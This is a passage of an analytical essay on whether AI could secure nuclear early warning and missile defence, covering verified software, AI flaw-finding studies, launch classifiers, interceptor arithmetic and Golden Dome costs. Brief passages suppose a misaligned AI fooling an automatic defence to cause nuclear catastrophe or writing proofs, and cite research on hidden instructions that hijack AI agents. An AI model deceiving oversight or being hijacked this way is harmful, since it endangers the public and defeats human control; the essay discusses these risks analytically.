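In February 2017 the hackers attacked the new version in flight. They had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's compartment, but they couldn't break out of that compartment. DARPA says the two test pilots on board couldn't tell any difference in how the helicopter flew. In 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack a small drone from the same programme, and Gernot (2021) reports on the seL4 mailing list that they failed.

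These accounts come from people who built or paid for the software, and a helicopter's mission computer is much simpler than a national warning centre. Still, it is impressive that experts who had the source code and some access to the machine could get no further. Defence firms are now using the method too. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports an initial integration of seL4 into its aircraft mission software.

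Proofs have been too laborious for most software, and Boeing's engineers avoided much of the work by relying on a verified core. An AI that is good at mathematics and programming could extend proofs to far more of the system. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small separate program can check every step. If that checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, even one written by a misaligned AI. People would still have to make sure the AI had proved the right property.

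### What a proof leaves out

The seL4 proofs assume that the hardware behaves correctly. They also exclude timing channels, which leak information through how long an operation takes. Little Bird's network software had no proof, and the argument that the whole aircraft was secure remained informal. The developers' worked example did not cover radio jamming. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack on drones that threatens both DARPA's approach and systems that only monitor the software as it runs.

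Proofs about software can't stop a factory from delivering an altered chip or someone from bribing an operator. Engineers can also prove that software meets its specification when the specification itself is wrong.

Software proofs might not have prevented the Cold War false alarms. In June 1980 a chip failed, and a software proof would have assumed that the chip worked. In 1983 the satellite did detect infrared light, so software that met its specification could still have reported a launch if the specification was wrong about what such light meant. In 1979 a simulated attack reached the live displays. Verified compartments could have prevented that, but only if somebody had specified that test data must never enter the live system.

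### Finding the flaws first

Most warning software won't have proofs soon, so defenders still need to find its flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to use for defence. The public couldn't have it. This scheme, Project Glasswing, is a small test of whether defenders will be safe if they get capable AI first.

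Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic doesn't serve. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by about two thirds afterwards.

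The last result is weaker than it sounds, because the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If firms disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the exploited share halves. Mosk attributes the result to firms finding flaws that attackers hadn't yet discovered. This is plausible, and finding those flaws early should help later, but it doesn't show that attackers ran short of flaws to exploit. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes.

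Volunteers who maintain open-source software have had a harder time keeping up. In May, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many of the reports were recent, but Anthropic also said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By November the company claimed 37,966 findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck could find public fixes for only 217 of them, or 0.57 per cent. Nobody had yet checked most of the findings, so that percentage is a little unfair, but 217 is still only about 4 per cent of the 5,276 that Garrity counted as real and distinct.

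Staffing probably explains the difference. Microsoft has shipped more than 5,100 fixes so far in 2026, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), and a volunteer can't work at that scale. A defence ministry has money for engineers, but it can't update a warning centre as casually as a web browser. Hayes describes strict central control over changes to the American system's architecture and procedures. There are good reasons for this control, but a known flaw might stay unfixed for a long time as a result. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* even doubts whether credible modifications to present strategic systems could protect them from the weaknesses AI will find.

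Slow patching is becoming more dangerous because attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have found at least one operation that no longer needs a human to turn a new patch into a working attack. In *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI can turn known flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 cases and GPT-5.5 in 120, with a two-hour limit per case. Standard defences were switched off for those results. Switching them on reduced the success rate substantially, but not to zero.

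Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*. They asked AI systems to attack and repair software in five test environments whose flaws were not public, so the AI couldn't have seen the answers. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. The results suggest that an AI able to break a program can't always repair it, but they don't show that attackers win three times out of five, because the two tasks had different scoring rules.

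Heldt and colleagues also tested what happened after a defender had stopped the original attack. Another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18 per cent. The figure is rough because the intervals weren't independent and some came from unfinished repairs. It is still a good reason to keep testing a repaired system with other attacks before anybody relies on it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It points out that attackers can use whatever works, while defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools and have no standard way to check the quality of AI tools.

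How well AI can protect warning systems depends a lot on whether two AIs of similar ability find the same flaws. If they do, an aligned AI that searches first can leave few for a misaligned one. There is some evidence that different searches find the same flaws. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers, told users that researchers had independently rediscovered several bugs that AI tools had already found.

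But an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed. Suppose, for illustration, that ten usable flaws remain and the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each. The chance of finding at least one is about 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if only one flaw remains. This is a reason to combine flaw-finding with proofs, and to keep as little code as possible in the parts that an attacker could use to fake an alarm. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the advantage goes to defenders who can repair their software quickly, so early warning will benefit only if its owners learn to do that.

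### Telling launches from noise

Machine learning could also help at the sensor. A classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) could learn from past launches how a missile's plume brightens, moves and fades. It might then recognise a missile sooner, or reject a reflection that an older program would have misclassified as a launch. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a debate among scholars about whether this would make nuclear war less likely. Some expect more accurate and timely warning to give leaders more time to think. Others fear that machines will act so quickly that a crisis escalates before people can step in.

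Satellites record plenty of space launches and missile tests, so a classifier can learn what a single launch looks like. As with interceptors, there are no data from a large nuclear attack, with jamming and nuclear explosions in the background. Engineers can simulate such an attack, but the classifier will then learn any mistakes in the simulation.

Very rare errors are also hard to test for. If a classifier gives no false alarms in N independent trials, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials without a false alarm, which would take 57 years at one trial every ten minutes. More satellites could speed this up, but only if their errors were independent.

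An attacker can fool a classifier with small, carefully chosen changes to its input. Training the classifier on examples of such attacks doesn't always help. Help Net Security reports that in research on a related weakness, hidden instructions that hijack AI agents, agents retrained on a bigger set of attacks became easier to hijack in three out of four tests.

In ChinaTalk's interview *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, describes a similar concern among some experts, that AI in nuclear decision support would give hackers new ways in and let adversaries plant false information. Vaddi thinks people may have focused on this too much, given how limited the planned uses are. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, replies in the same interview that AI can also detect fakes. That is a fair point if the AI that checks the data is separate from the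 one it is checking. If they share a model or training data, they may both miss the same fakes.

Tampering with satellite data is probably a bigger worry for early warning than a fooled classifier. To fool a classifier, an attacker has to control either the light that reaches the satellite or the data it sends down. The data are the easier target, and anyone who can rewrite them can simply insert a convincing false launch. Secure links and verified software would do more to prevent that than a better classifier.

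Officers may also trust the system too much, because they get less practice at doubting it as it improves. An officer who has seen no false alarms in ten years may assume that an alarm is real instead of looking for a fault. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recommends training operators for surprise, and exercises with realistic fake attacks could preserve some healthy suspicion. Procedures can also loosen at the wrong moment. In the regional system that Hayes describes, operators normally had to take two separate actions to release a missile report, but a site commander could reduce this to one during a crisis.

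To address such worries, McGuire would use AI in early warning but keep it out of the decision to launch, which he thinks the president must make. He calls a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control "profoundly wrong" because AI will be so useful for detection. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of the launch decision. This division is sensible, since an accidental war would be far worse than a delay of a few minutes for human thought. But it doesn't protect a president whose only information comes from the AI.

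AI in early warning would be safest as an extra source of advice alongside the original sensor data, with no power to alter the data or block officers from seeing them. It should also be readier to question an alarm than to confirm one, because wrongly confirming a false alarm may start a nuclear war, whereas a country that wrongly dismisses a real attack can still retaliate if it has submarines at sea, although it may lose the missiles in its silos. A government that plans to launch on warning may not accept a higher risk of missing a real attack.

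## Could AI design a missile defence that stops a large attack?

An aligned weak AGI could probably design a much better missile defence than any country has now, but stopping a large attack would still be very difficult. Several of the main obstacles have little to do with how good the design is. A large attack here means about 1,000 warheads, roughly two thirds of what New START allowed Russia to deploy.

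American defences against ICBMs try to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The interceptor is a rocket that carries a kill vehicle, a small craft with sensors and thrusters that steers itself into the target. The warhead is about a metre long and travels at more than 7 km per second, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by a panel of physicists. The panel considered only attacks by one to ten North Korean missiles, and expected Russian or Chinese attacks to be much harder to stop.

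### Boost, midcourse and terminal defence

Destroying a missile during the boost phase removes all its warheads and decoys at once, but the defender has very little time. The panel estimates that sensors would detect a solid-fuel missile such as North Korea's Hwasong-18 about 30 seconds after launch, and that computers would need another 15 seconds to work out where to send an interceptor. To protect Boston, the interceptor would have to hit within 145 seconds of the missile's launch. That leaves 100 seconds for it to reach the missile, find the dim body beside the bright exhaust, and hit it while it is still accelerating.

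Few places are close enough to a launch site for interceptors to reach a missile in time. In the panel's model, no ship or drone at a safe distance could protect Boston from a missile launched from the north of North Korea, even with automatic firing and interceptors that fly at 5 km per second. Russia and China can launch from much deeper inland, so only interceptors in orbit could reach their missiles in time. Even a successful hit may leave a live warhead that falls short of its target, perhaps in Canada.

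A powerful laser would ease the time problem, since light arrives almost instantly. The panel repeats an older estimate that a 3-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile up to about 300 km away. The lasers on some American destroyers have about a fiftieth of that power, and the panel doesn't expect lasers to be able to stop ICBMs within 15 years. That forecast assumes research continues at an ordinary pace, so it may be too pessimistic if AI speeds research up a lot.

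The midcourse phase is long enough for more than one interception attempt, and interceptors at a few bases can cover a continent. The only system that defends the US mainland against ICBMs, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), works in this phase. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, and each of the 44 costs about $70 million. Its crews would fire four or five at every object that might be a warhead, so they could engage only eight to eleven objects. The main obstacle is working out which object is the warhead.

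In the terminal phase, air drag exposes light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before the warhead explodes, so interceptors must be close to whatever they protect. THAAD, an American system for stopping shorter-range missiles, can reach about 200 km, but it would need faster interceptors to have a chance against ICBM warheads. A country could protect its capital or a missile base with nearby interceptors, but protecting every city would take a great many sites, and nuclear explosions in the atmosphere could blind their sensors.

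Defences have done fairly well in combat against shorter-range missiles. Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, after giving advance warning. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israeli and American defences seem to have stopped 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. The damage was slight because the missiles carried conventional explosives and their targets included hardened air bases. But a national defence that stopped 80 per cent of 1,000 nuclear warheads would still let 200 through.

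### Why decoys are hard to tell from warheads

Space has no air to slow a light decoy, so a foil balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, at the same speed.

An attacker can release balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons beside it. Hiding the warhead probably works better because the attacker does not have to imitate a warhead. It can give every balloon a slightly different shape, coating and temperature, so the defender has no standard appearance to look for.

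A GMD kill vehicle first detects these objects about a minute before impact, and they look like points of light until the last few seconds. Its computer compares them with a warhead description that engineers loaded in advance. Current kill vehicles can receive only limited help from ground radars.

AI could improve on this. A heavy warhead changes temperature more slowly than an empty balloon and may wobble differently. Software that combined radar and infrared data over 20 minutes might find patterns that no engineer had thought to look for. But if the attacker heats and spins the balloons to match the warhead, the sensors may not record any difference for the software to find. Better sensors would help more. In 2012 the US National Academies recommended several high-frequency radars along the likely paths of the missiles, and GMD still doesn't have that kind of continuous coverage.

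The defender also doesn't know which decoys the enemy will use. By 2021 no GMD test had included complex countermeasures. In tests that included decoys, engineers made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to expect the difference. An AI trained on such tests would learn to recognise its own side's decoys, which might not help it recognise the enemy's.

The attacker can also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 km across that would block the signals of the large radars that track warheads for GMD. Higher-frequency radars might still track objects part of the time, but would have more trouble telling them apart.

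### How many interceptors would a large attack take?

Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of destroying a warhead, and the defender fires four at each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that all four miss is 0.45⁴, or about 4.1 per cent. The defender then has about a 66 per cent chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of ten. In an attack of 1,000, the defender would have to fire 4,000 interceptors, and about 41 warheads would still get through on average.

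Forty-one nuclear explosions would be far better than 1,000, but still a catastrophe. The American Physical Society's panel estimates that a single warhead over a major city could kill a million people.

To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 warheads, the defender has to reduce each one's chance of getting through to about one in 10,000. This takes 12 shots per warhead, or 12,000 interceptors, which would cost $840 billion at GMD's price.

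These figures assume that one miss doesn't make another more likely. That is optimistic, because all the interceptors may have the same design flaw, or a good decoy may fool them all. The last column of the table assumes that decoys hide one warhead in ten so well that every shot at it misses.

| Shots per warhead | Interceptors fired at 1,000 warheads | Warheads that arrive if misses are independent | Warheads that arrive if decoys hide one in ten |
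|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4,000 | 41 | 137 |
| 8 | 8,000 | 2 | 102 |
| 12 | 12,000 | fewer than 1 | 100 |

If interceptors miss independently of one another, tripling their number stops nearly all of the remaining warheads. But if they miss because some warheads are hidden, about 100 arrive no matter how many interceptors the defender fires. The attacker might also put the same decoy on every missile. If that decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling the defence completely, there is a 10 per cent chance that all 1,000 warheads get through.

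Decoys use up interceptors too. If each of 1,000 warheads travels with nine convincing balloons, the defender has to shoot at 10,000 objects, and 12 shots at each would take 120,000 interceptors.

Adding a defence in another phase can help more than firing extra shots in the same one, because a decoy balloon that fools a midcourse interceptor doesn't protect a missile that is still boosting. If boost, midcourse and terminal layers each stopped 80 per cent of the warheads that reached them, only 8 out of 1,000 would arrive. But the layers wouldn't be fully independent. Debris from a missile hit during boost could confuse the midcourse sensors, and a hacker who got into a shared command network might disable every layer at once.

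### Does the test record support 55 per cent?

The 55 per cent figure matches GMD's test record. The American Physical Society counts 20 intercept tests since 1999, of which 11 destroyed their targets. With so few tests, the true success rate could plausibly be from 34 to 74 per cent. At four shots per warhead, about 190 of the 1,000 warheads would get through at the lowest rate and about 5 at the highest.

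The tests also used several kinds of kill vehicle with different success rates, so the best of them may do better than the average. But the tests were much easier than a war would be. For every successful test, the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, picked a time when the sun would light up the target against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that flew as far as an ICBM. The agency has never tested GMD against several missiles at once. It has fired more than one interceptor at a target only once, so there is almost no evidence about whether misses are independent.

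The agency is more optimistic than the physicists. Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022) reports that the agency disagreed with an earlier edition of their study. The Pentagon's testing director has concluded that GMD can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. That may well be true, but the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* expects even a moderate attack to overwhelm 44 interceptors.

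### Why an orbital defence needs so many satellites

An interceptor in orbit can reach a missile over the middle of Russia or China, but it can't stay above one place. A satellite a few hundred kilometres up circles the Earth in about 90 minutes while the Earth turns beneath it, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are too far away to reach a missile launched from a particular site.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate how many satellites a defender needs for each one within reach. In one example, a hypothetical North Korean missile burns for 100 seconds, and the defender takes 30 seconds to detect it and fire. The calculation then goes roughly like this:

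1. An interceptor that flies at 4 km per second has 70 seconds left, so it can reach 280 km.
2. A circle with that radius covers about 246,000 square kilometres.
3. The satellites pass over a band that runs from the latitude of northern North Korea to the same latitude in the south. Its area is about 347 million square kilometres.
4. Dividing the band by the circle gives about 1,400 satellites for each one within reach.

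The defender would need more than 5,000 satellites to have one interceptor for each of four missiles launched together. Missiles that burn for longer require fewer satellites, because doubling an interceptor's flight time quadruples the area it can cover. If the missiles burned for 190 seconds, as Stein and colleagues assume for those in China's new silos, the defender would need only about 270 satellites for each interceptor within reach. But those silo fields hold around 100 missiles each, so the total could still be tens of thousands of satellites.

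*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* claims that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably destroy a single Hwasong-18. The American Physical Society's study is the likely source, since it gives the same number for the same missile. However, the number depends on several conditions that the essay leaves out:

- The system fires automatically. If people have 30 seconds to decide, it needs at least 3,600 interceptors.
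- The missile uses solid fuel and burns quickly. For the slower-burning, liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, 400 interceptors might be enough.
- The 1,600 interceptors ensure that one is within reach, but it could still miss. "Reliably" is therefore too strong.
- Some northern American cities and all of Alaska have no protection.
- The missiles in an attack leave at about the same time. Ten together would require about 16,000 interceptors, but new interceptors move into place after about 200 seconds, so 1,600 could cover ten missiles launched four minutes apart.

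The panel adds that concentrating the satellites near the right latitude might halve the number. So 1,600 is a reasonable rough figure for a Hwasong-18, but not for every North Korean missile.

### What would Golden Dome cost, and what would it stop?

President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile defence, Golden Dome, calls for interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in May 2026 that a system with the abilities described in the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon had not published its design, so the CBO based its estimate on a design of its own.

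The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost Estimate* quotes details of the CBO's design, in which 7,800 satellites could engage ten missiles launched at almost the same time. Air drag would pull each satellite out of orbit after about five years, so the United States would need to buy roughly 30,000 to keep 7,800 in orbit for 20 years. Each satellite would cost $22 million on average, and the whole layer would cost $743 billion, including operations.

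That is 780 satellites per missile, about half the American Physical Society's figure for a Hwasong-18. The two designs differ in their orbits and probably in their reaction times. Stein and colleagues infer that the CBO allowed only about 15 seconds between the missile's launch and the interceptor's.

The CBO says its system would be far more capable than today's defences but couldn't fully counter a large attack by Russia or China. If an enemy launched 100 missiles at once and the orbital layer destroyed all ten that it could engage, the other layers would face the remaining 90. The orbital layer might destroy fewer than ten, because some interceptors would miss. *Cost estimate for Golden Dome missile defense system balloons to $1.2 trillion* quotes the CBO's distinction between being able to "fully engage" an attack and being able to "fully defeat" it.

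The Pentagon estimates the cost at $185 billion. According to The Fiscal Times' *Trump’s ‘Golden Dome’ Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026), this covers deployment over ten years, so comparing it directly with the CBO's figure is unfair. The Pentagon may also be planning a smaller system, or expecting to pay for part of it from other budgets.

Golden Dome might even leave out the orbital layer. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told lawmakers that the Pentagon wouldn't produce space-based boost-phase interceptors if it couldn't do so affordably. Defense One (2026) reports that without them the CBO's cost estimate falls to $448 billion. Leaving them out would make Golden Dome much cheaper but would also remove the layer that destroys missiles before they release their decoys.

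### What could better design change?

Guidance is one area that a large workforce of competent AIs could improve a lot. GMD's kill vehicles are complicated and slow to build, which leads to quality problems, and the Missile Defense Agency has made seven major attempts to fix them in 15 years. AIs could simulate each failure, check every part and redesign the weak ones. If this raised each interceptor's chance of a hit from 55 to 90 per cent, four shots per warhead would give the defender a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 1,000 warheads, using 4,000 interceptors instead of 12,000.

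Better integration could save nearly as many interceptors. GMD can't yet reliably detect whether an interceptor has destroyed a warhead, so its crews plan to fire several at once. Suppose they could fire four at each warhead, check the results, and fire four more only at the survivors, for up to three rounds. With a 55 per cent chance per shot and independent misses, they would use about 4,200 interceptors on average and stop as many warheads as they would by firing 12,000. This would require fast communications, sensors that recognise a destroyed warhead, and enough time for three rounds. AI could help to design the first two, but it can't lengthen the warheads' flight time.

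AI could also shorten reaction times. The panel suggests machine learning might help satellites work out a missile's course sooner, though nobody has measured by how much. In the example of a missile that burns for 100 seconds, cutting the reaction time from 30 seconds to 15 would reduce the number of satellites needed to keep one within reach of the missile from about 1,400 to about 960.

But 15 seconds is too short for anyone to decide whether to fire. Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might fire at a peaceful space launch, and that China could make it waste interceptors by launching cheap rockets that look like missiles. A defence that fires automatically over Russia or China would also give a misaligned AI another system to fool, which could help it cause a nuclear catastrophe.

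Even if the defender reacted instantly, it would still need about 690 satellites for each one within reach of its target, because of orbital mechanics, which design cannot change. Faster interceptors could reach further, but they need more fuel, including fuel to carry the extra fuel. Stein and colleagues cite an estimate by David Wright that a 9.9 km per second interceptor would weigh nearly 20 tonnes. They find that 8 km per second interceptors would need the fewest satellites but cost the most overall.

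Testing would also take a long time. To be 95 per cent confident that an interceptor hits at least 90 per cent of the time, engineers would need 29 hits in a row. At GMD's past pace of 20 tests in 25 years, 29 tests would take about 36 years, and at $200 million to $300 million each, they would cost $6 billion to $9 billion. Tests could happen more often if the government spent more on staff and test ranges. The US Navy tests its Trident missiles about five times a year, and at that rate 29 tests would take about six years.

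Simulations could replace some of these tests. The Pentagon's testing office says GMD's current simulations aren't realistic enough to measure its effectiveness, and AI could probably write better ones. But engineers would still have to check them against real flights, especially how they model decoys.

Factory capacity is the other physical limit. Building 12,000 interceptors in ten years would require 100 a month, whereas the United States has 44 in service two decades after it began deploying GMD. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggests that a massive increase in industrial output might make missile defence possible. AI could help by designing production lines and running robots, but people or machines would have to build the factories before any interceptors could be made.

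### Would AI make interceptors cheap?

An optimist about AI-built missile defence might argue that AI will cut the cost of interceptors by orders of magnitude, meaning by a factor of ten, a hundred or more. The argument could go like this:

1. Most of an interceptor's price pays for skilled work, and little of it for materials.
2. AI can do that work for almost nothing.
3. Factories can then make interceptors in large numbers, which lowers the price further.
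4. With interceptors this cheap, a country can afford to stop a large attack.

The claim about skilled work is plausible. The Pentagon expects to spend $18 billion on the successor to GMD's current interceptor and plans to make only 31, ten of them for testing. That is more than half a billion dollars each, and much of it must be development cost, which a longer production run would spread over more interceptors.

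Cost estimates for orbital interceptors vary even more. Stein and colleagues found figures from $1.3 million to more than $110 million each. The lowest come from Brilliant Pebbles, a Reagan-era design that the United States never deployed. The highest come from one-off spacecraft that tested similar technology in orbit, so mass-produced interceptors should cost much less. But nobody has built the cheap designs, which is a reason to doubt the low estimates. The kill vehicle on one version of GMD's interceptor cost about $60 million in today's money, excluding the rocket.

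If AI did the skilled work for free, the price of an interceptor would fall only by skilled work's share of it. If that share is 90 per cent, the price would fall to a tenth of what it is now. For it to fall to a hundredth, the share would have to be 99 per cent. Some of the skilled work is physical, such as assembling sensors and loading fuel, and an AI would need robots to do it.

Launch costs limit how cheap orbital interceptors can become. C4ISRNET's *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025) is right that most of the money goes on the interceptors, which leaves a lot of room for savings there. The CBO puts launch at less than 5 per cent of the total, assuming new rockets will be cheaper than today's. But if launch is 4 per cent of the cost, the system would be only 25 times cheaper even if the satellites were free. Making it a hundred times cheaper would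 also require lighter interceptors or much cheaper rockets.

Mass production should lower the price. Suppose, for illustration, that it falls by 15 per cent each time total output doubles. Going from 44 interceptors to 12,000 takes about eight doublings, which would bring the price down from $70 million to about $19 million by the end of the order. The whole order would cost roughly $300 billion instead of $840 billion, which is a big saving but only a factor of about three.

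The best evidence for larger savings comes from Starlink, SpaceX's network of more than 10,000 communications satellites. The American Physical Society's panel puts the planned cost of building and launching them at about $3 million per tonne. The National Academies' cost estimates from 2012 imply $32 million to $54 million per tonne for orbital interceptors. If interceptors could be built and launched for as little per tonne as Starlink satellites, their cost would fall by a factor of 11 to 18, even without AGI.

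However, a communications satellite doesn't have to hit a target, and a company can tolerate some failures in a network of thousands, while a missile defence has to work the first time it's needed. The panel found no case in which the Pentagon had achieved such savings across a whole system. It therefore seems reasonable to hope for a tenfold cost reduction with AI's help, but there is no good evidence yet for a hundredfold one.

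If interceptors cost a tenth as much, a country could fire more of them from the ground, but about 100 of the 1,000 warheads would still arrive if decoys hid one in ten. Orbital interceptors would avoid most decoys, but they are much more expensive to begin with. The panel estimates that an attacker can add a missile for about $20 million, and that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much to match it. A tenfold reduction would still leave the defender paying about 100 times as much as the attacker.

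If the CBO's orbital layer became ten times cheaper, the same $743 billion could buy a defence against about 100 missiles launched together, instead of ten. The United States would have to keep 78,000 armed satellites in orbit and replace nearly 16,000 of them every year.

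## Would attackers gain as much from AI, and would a strong defence provoke war?

A shield that can stop 100 missiles launched together is much less useful if the enemy responds by building 200. Whether the defender can keep up depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the defender must spend to counter one more enemy weapon, divided by what the attacker spent on that weapon. When the ratio is above one, the defender can't keep up unless it is much richer than the attacker.

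Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, gives an example with illustrative prices in AI Frontiers. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender spends $10 for every dollar the attacker spends. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only ten cents per dollar, and building more interceptors makes sense.

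This example assumes that one interceptor stops one missile and that missiles don't get cheaper. The table doesn't rely on those assumptions. In the rows with 40 interceptors, each missile carries one warhead and nine convincing decoys, and the defender fires four interceptors at each of the ten objects.

| Price of an interceptor | Price of a missile | Interceptors needed per missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
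|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1 million | 1 | 10 |
| $100,000 | $1 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| $100,000 | $1 million | 40 | 4 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 40 | 40 |

So decoys can hand the advantage back to the attacker even if AI makes interceptors a hundred times cheaper and does nothing for missiles.

Real prices are less favourable to the defender. The American Physical Society's panel put the ratio of the defender's costs to the attacker's at about 1,000 for orbital interceptors. To bring that ratio down to one, AI would have to cut the defender's costs by a factor about 1,000 times larger than the attacker's.

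A rich country can afford a bad cost ratio against a poorer one. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, so if both countries spent the same share of their income on this contest, the United States could keep up at any ratio below 15. It couldn't do that against China, whose economy is much closer in size to its own.

### Would AI make only one side's weapons cheaper?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much aerospace spending goes on office work. He looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on production and launches.

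These figures support a smaller saving than a factor of ten. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still pay for production, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, AI would also have to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Some of that cut is possible, because production costs include engineers' time and parts whose price is mostly design and testing. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

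AI should cut the cost of missiles as much as the cost of defences, because both need much the same engineering. Pimpale's conclusion depends on the defender having a large lead in AI, so that its costs fall while its rival's stay the same. He estimates that the US currently leads China by about seven months, but thinks secrecy could widen that lead, and AI that helps develop better AI could widen it further.

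The attacker also starts with a cost advantage unrelated to AI. Russia has already paid for its missiles, while the United States would have to buy nearly all of its interceptors.

Some of the defender's AI research would help the attacker directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI developed for defence can also speed up offence, with unpredictable effects on the balance between them. Decoy design is a likely example. An engineer with software that can tell a warhead from a balloon could keep changing the balloon until the software gets it wrong. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says a country could also put misleading decoys on its own test missiles, so that a rival watching the tests trains its AI on bad data.

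### What happens when both sides build more?

AI might lower costs for attackers and defenders alike, so that both simply build more. Garfinkel and Dafoe study this case in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) using a contest success function, a formula that gives the attacker's expected success for any amount of attack and defence.

For software, their model favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender find A and D of them at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can then expect to have this many usable flaws:

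A × (1 − D/N)

With 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 it can use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has 9 again, and if both find all 100, it has none. The defender does better still if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe think might happen more often with highly optimised tools than with human searchers. This is encouraging for early warning, provided defenders find and fix flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

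Missiles behave differently. If A missiles face D interceptors, spread evenly, and each interceptor has a chance P of hitting, the expected number of missiles that get through is:

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of a hit and the defender fires four at each warhead, about 41 out of 1,000 warheads get through. If both sides double their forces, about 82 get through. To hold the number at 41 against 2,000 warheads, the defender needs about 9,700 interceptors, well over twice the original 4,000. Growth on both sides therefore favours the attacker, because a country cares about how many of its cities are destroyed, not the fraction of warheads it stops.

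Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled a warship that defends itself with anti-aircraft missiles. They doubt that a ship could ever put up a solid wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in one another's way, and they conclude that missile defence probably favours the attacker more and more as both sides grow. A continent has more room for interceptors than a ship, but it also has far more to protect, and the formula should hold as long as interceptors sometimes miss.

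Having better AI may not be enough for a defender. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a technology nears its best possible performance, a lead in AI brings little further advantage, and the outcome depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. Orbital interceptors have such a limit, because no design can keep a satellite in low orbit above one missile field.

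The defender does much better if the attacker's forces don't grow, since doubling only the interceptors cuts the number of warheads that arrive from 41 to about 2. A treaty that capped warheads could therefore help missile defence as much as a great deal of AI research, but a country that fears losing its deterrent is unlikely to sign one unless it also limits defences.

### Going round the shield

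An interceptor built to hit a warhead in space can't stop bombers or cruise missiles, which fly within the atmosphere. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that can supposedly travel thousands of miles to a coastal city. Winter-Levy also mentions smuggling. A state could try to hide small nuclear devices in an enemy's country, much as Ukraine hid drones deep inside Russia and used them to attack airfields.

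Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, describe how a desperate state could hide a large stockpile of warheads in a remote place and threaten to detonate them all at once, hoping the smoke and dust would wreck the climate for everyone. Interceptors couldn't stop this because the state wouldn't have to launch the warheads. It's unclear whether a leader would carry out the threat, or whether remote explosions would start enough fires to cause a nuclear winter.

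AI could also help detect bombers, drones and smuggled bombs, but each would need its own defence, paid for in addition to the missile shield.

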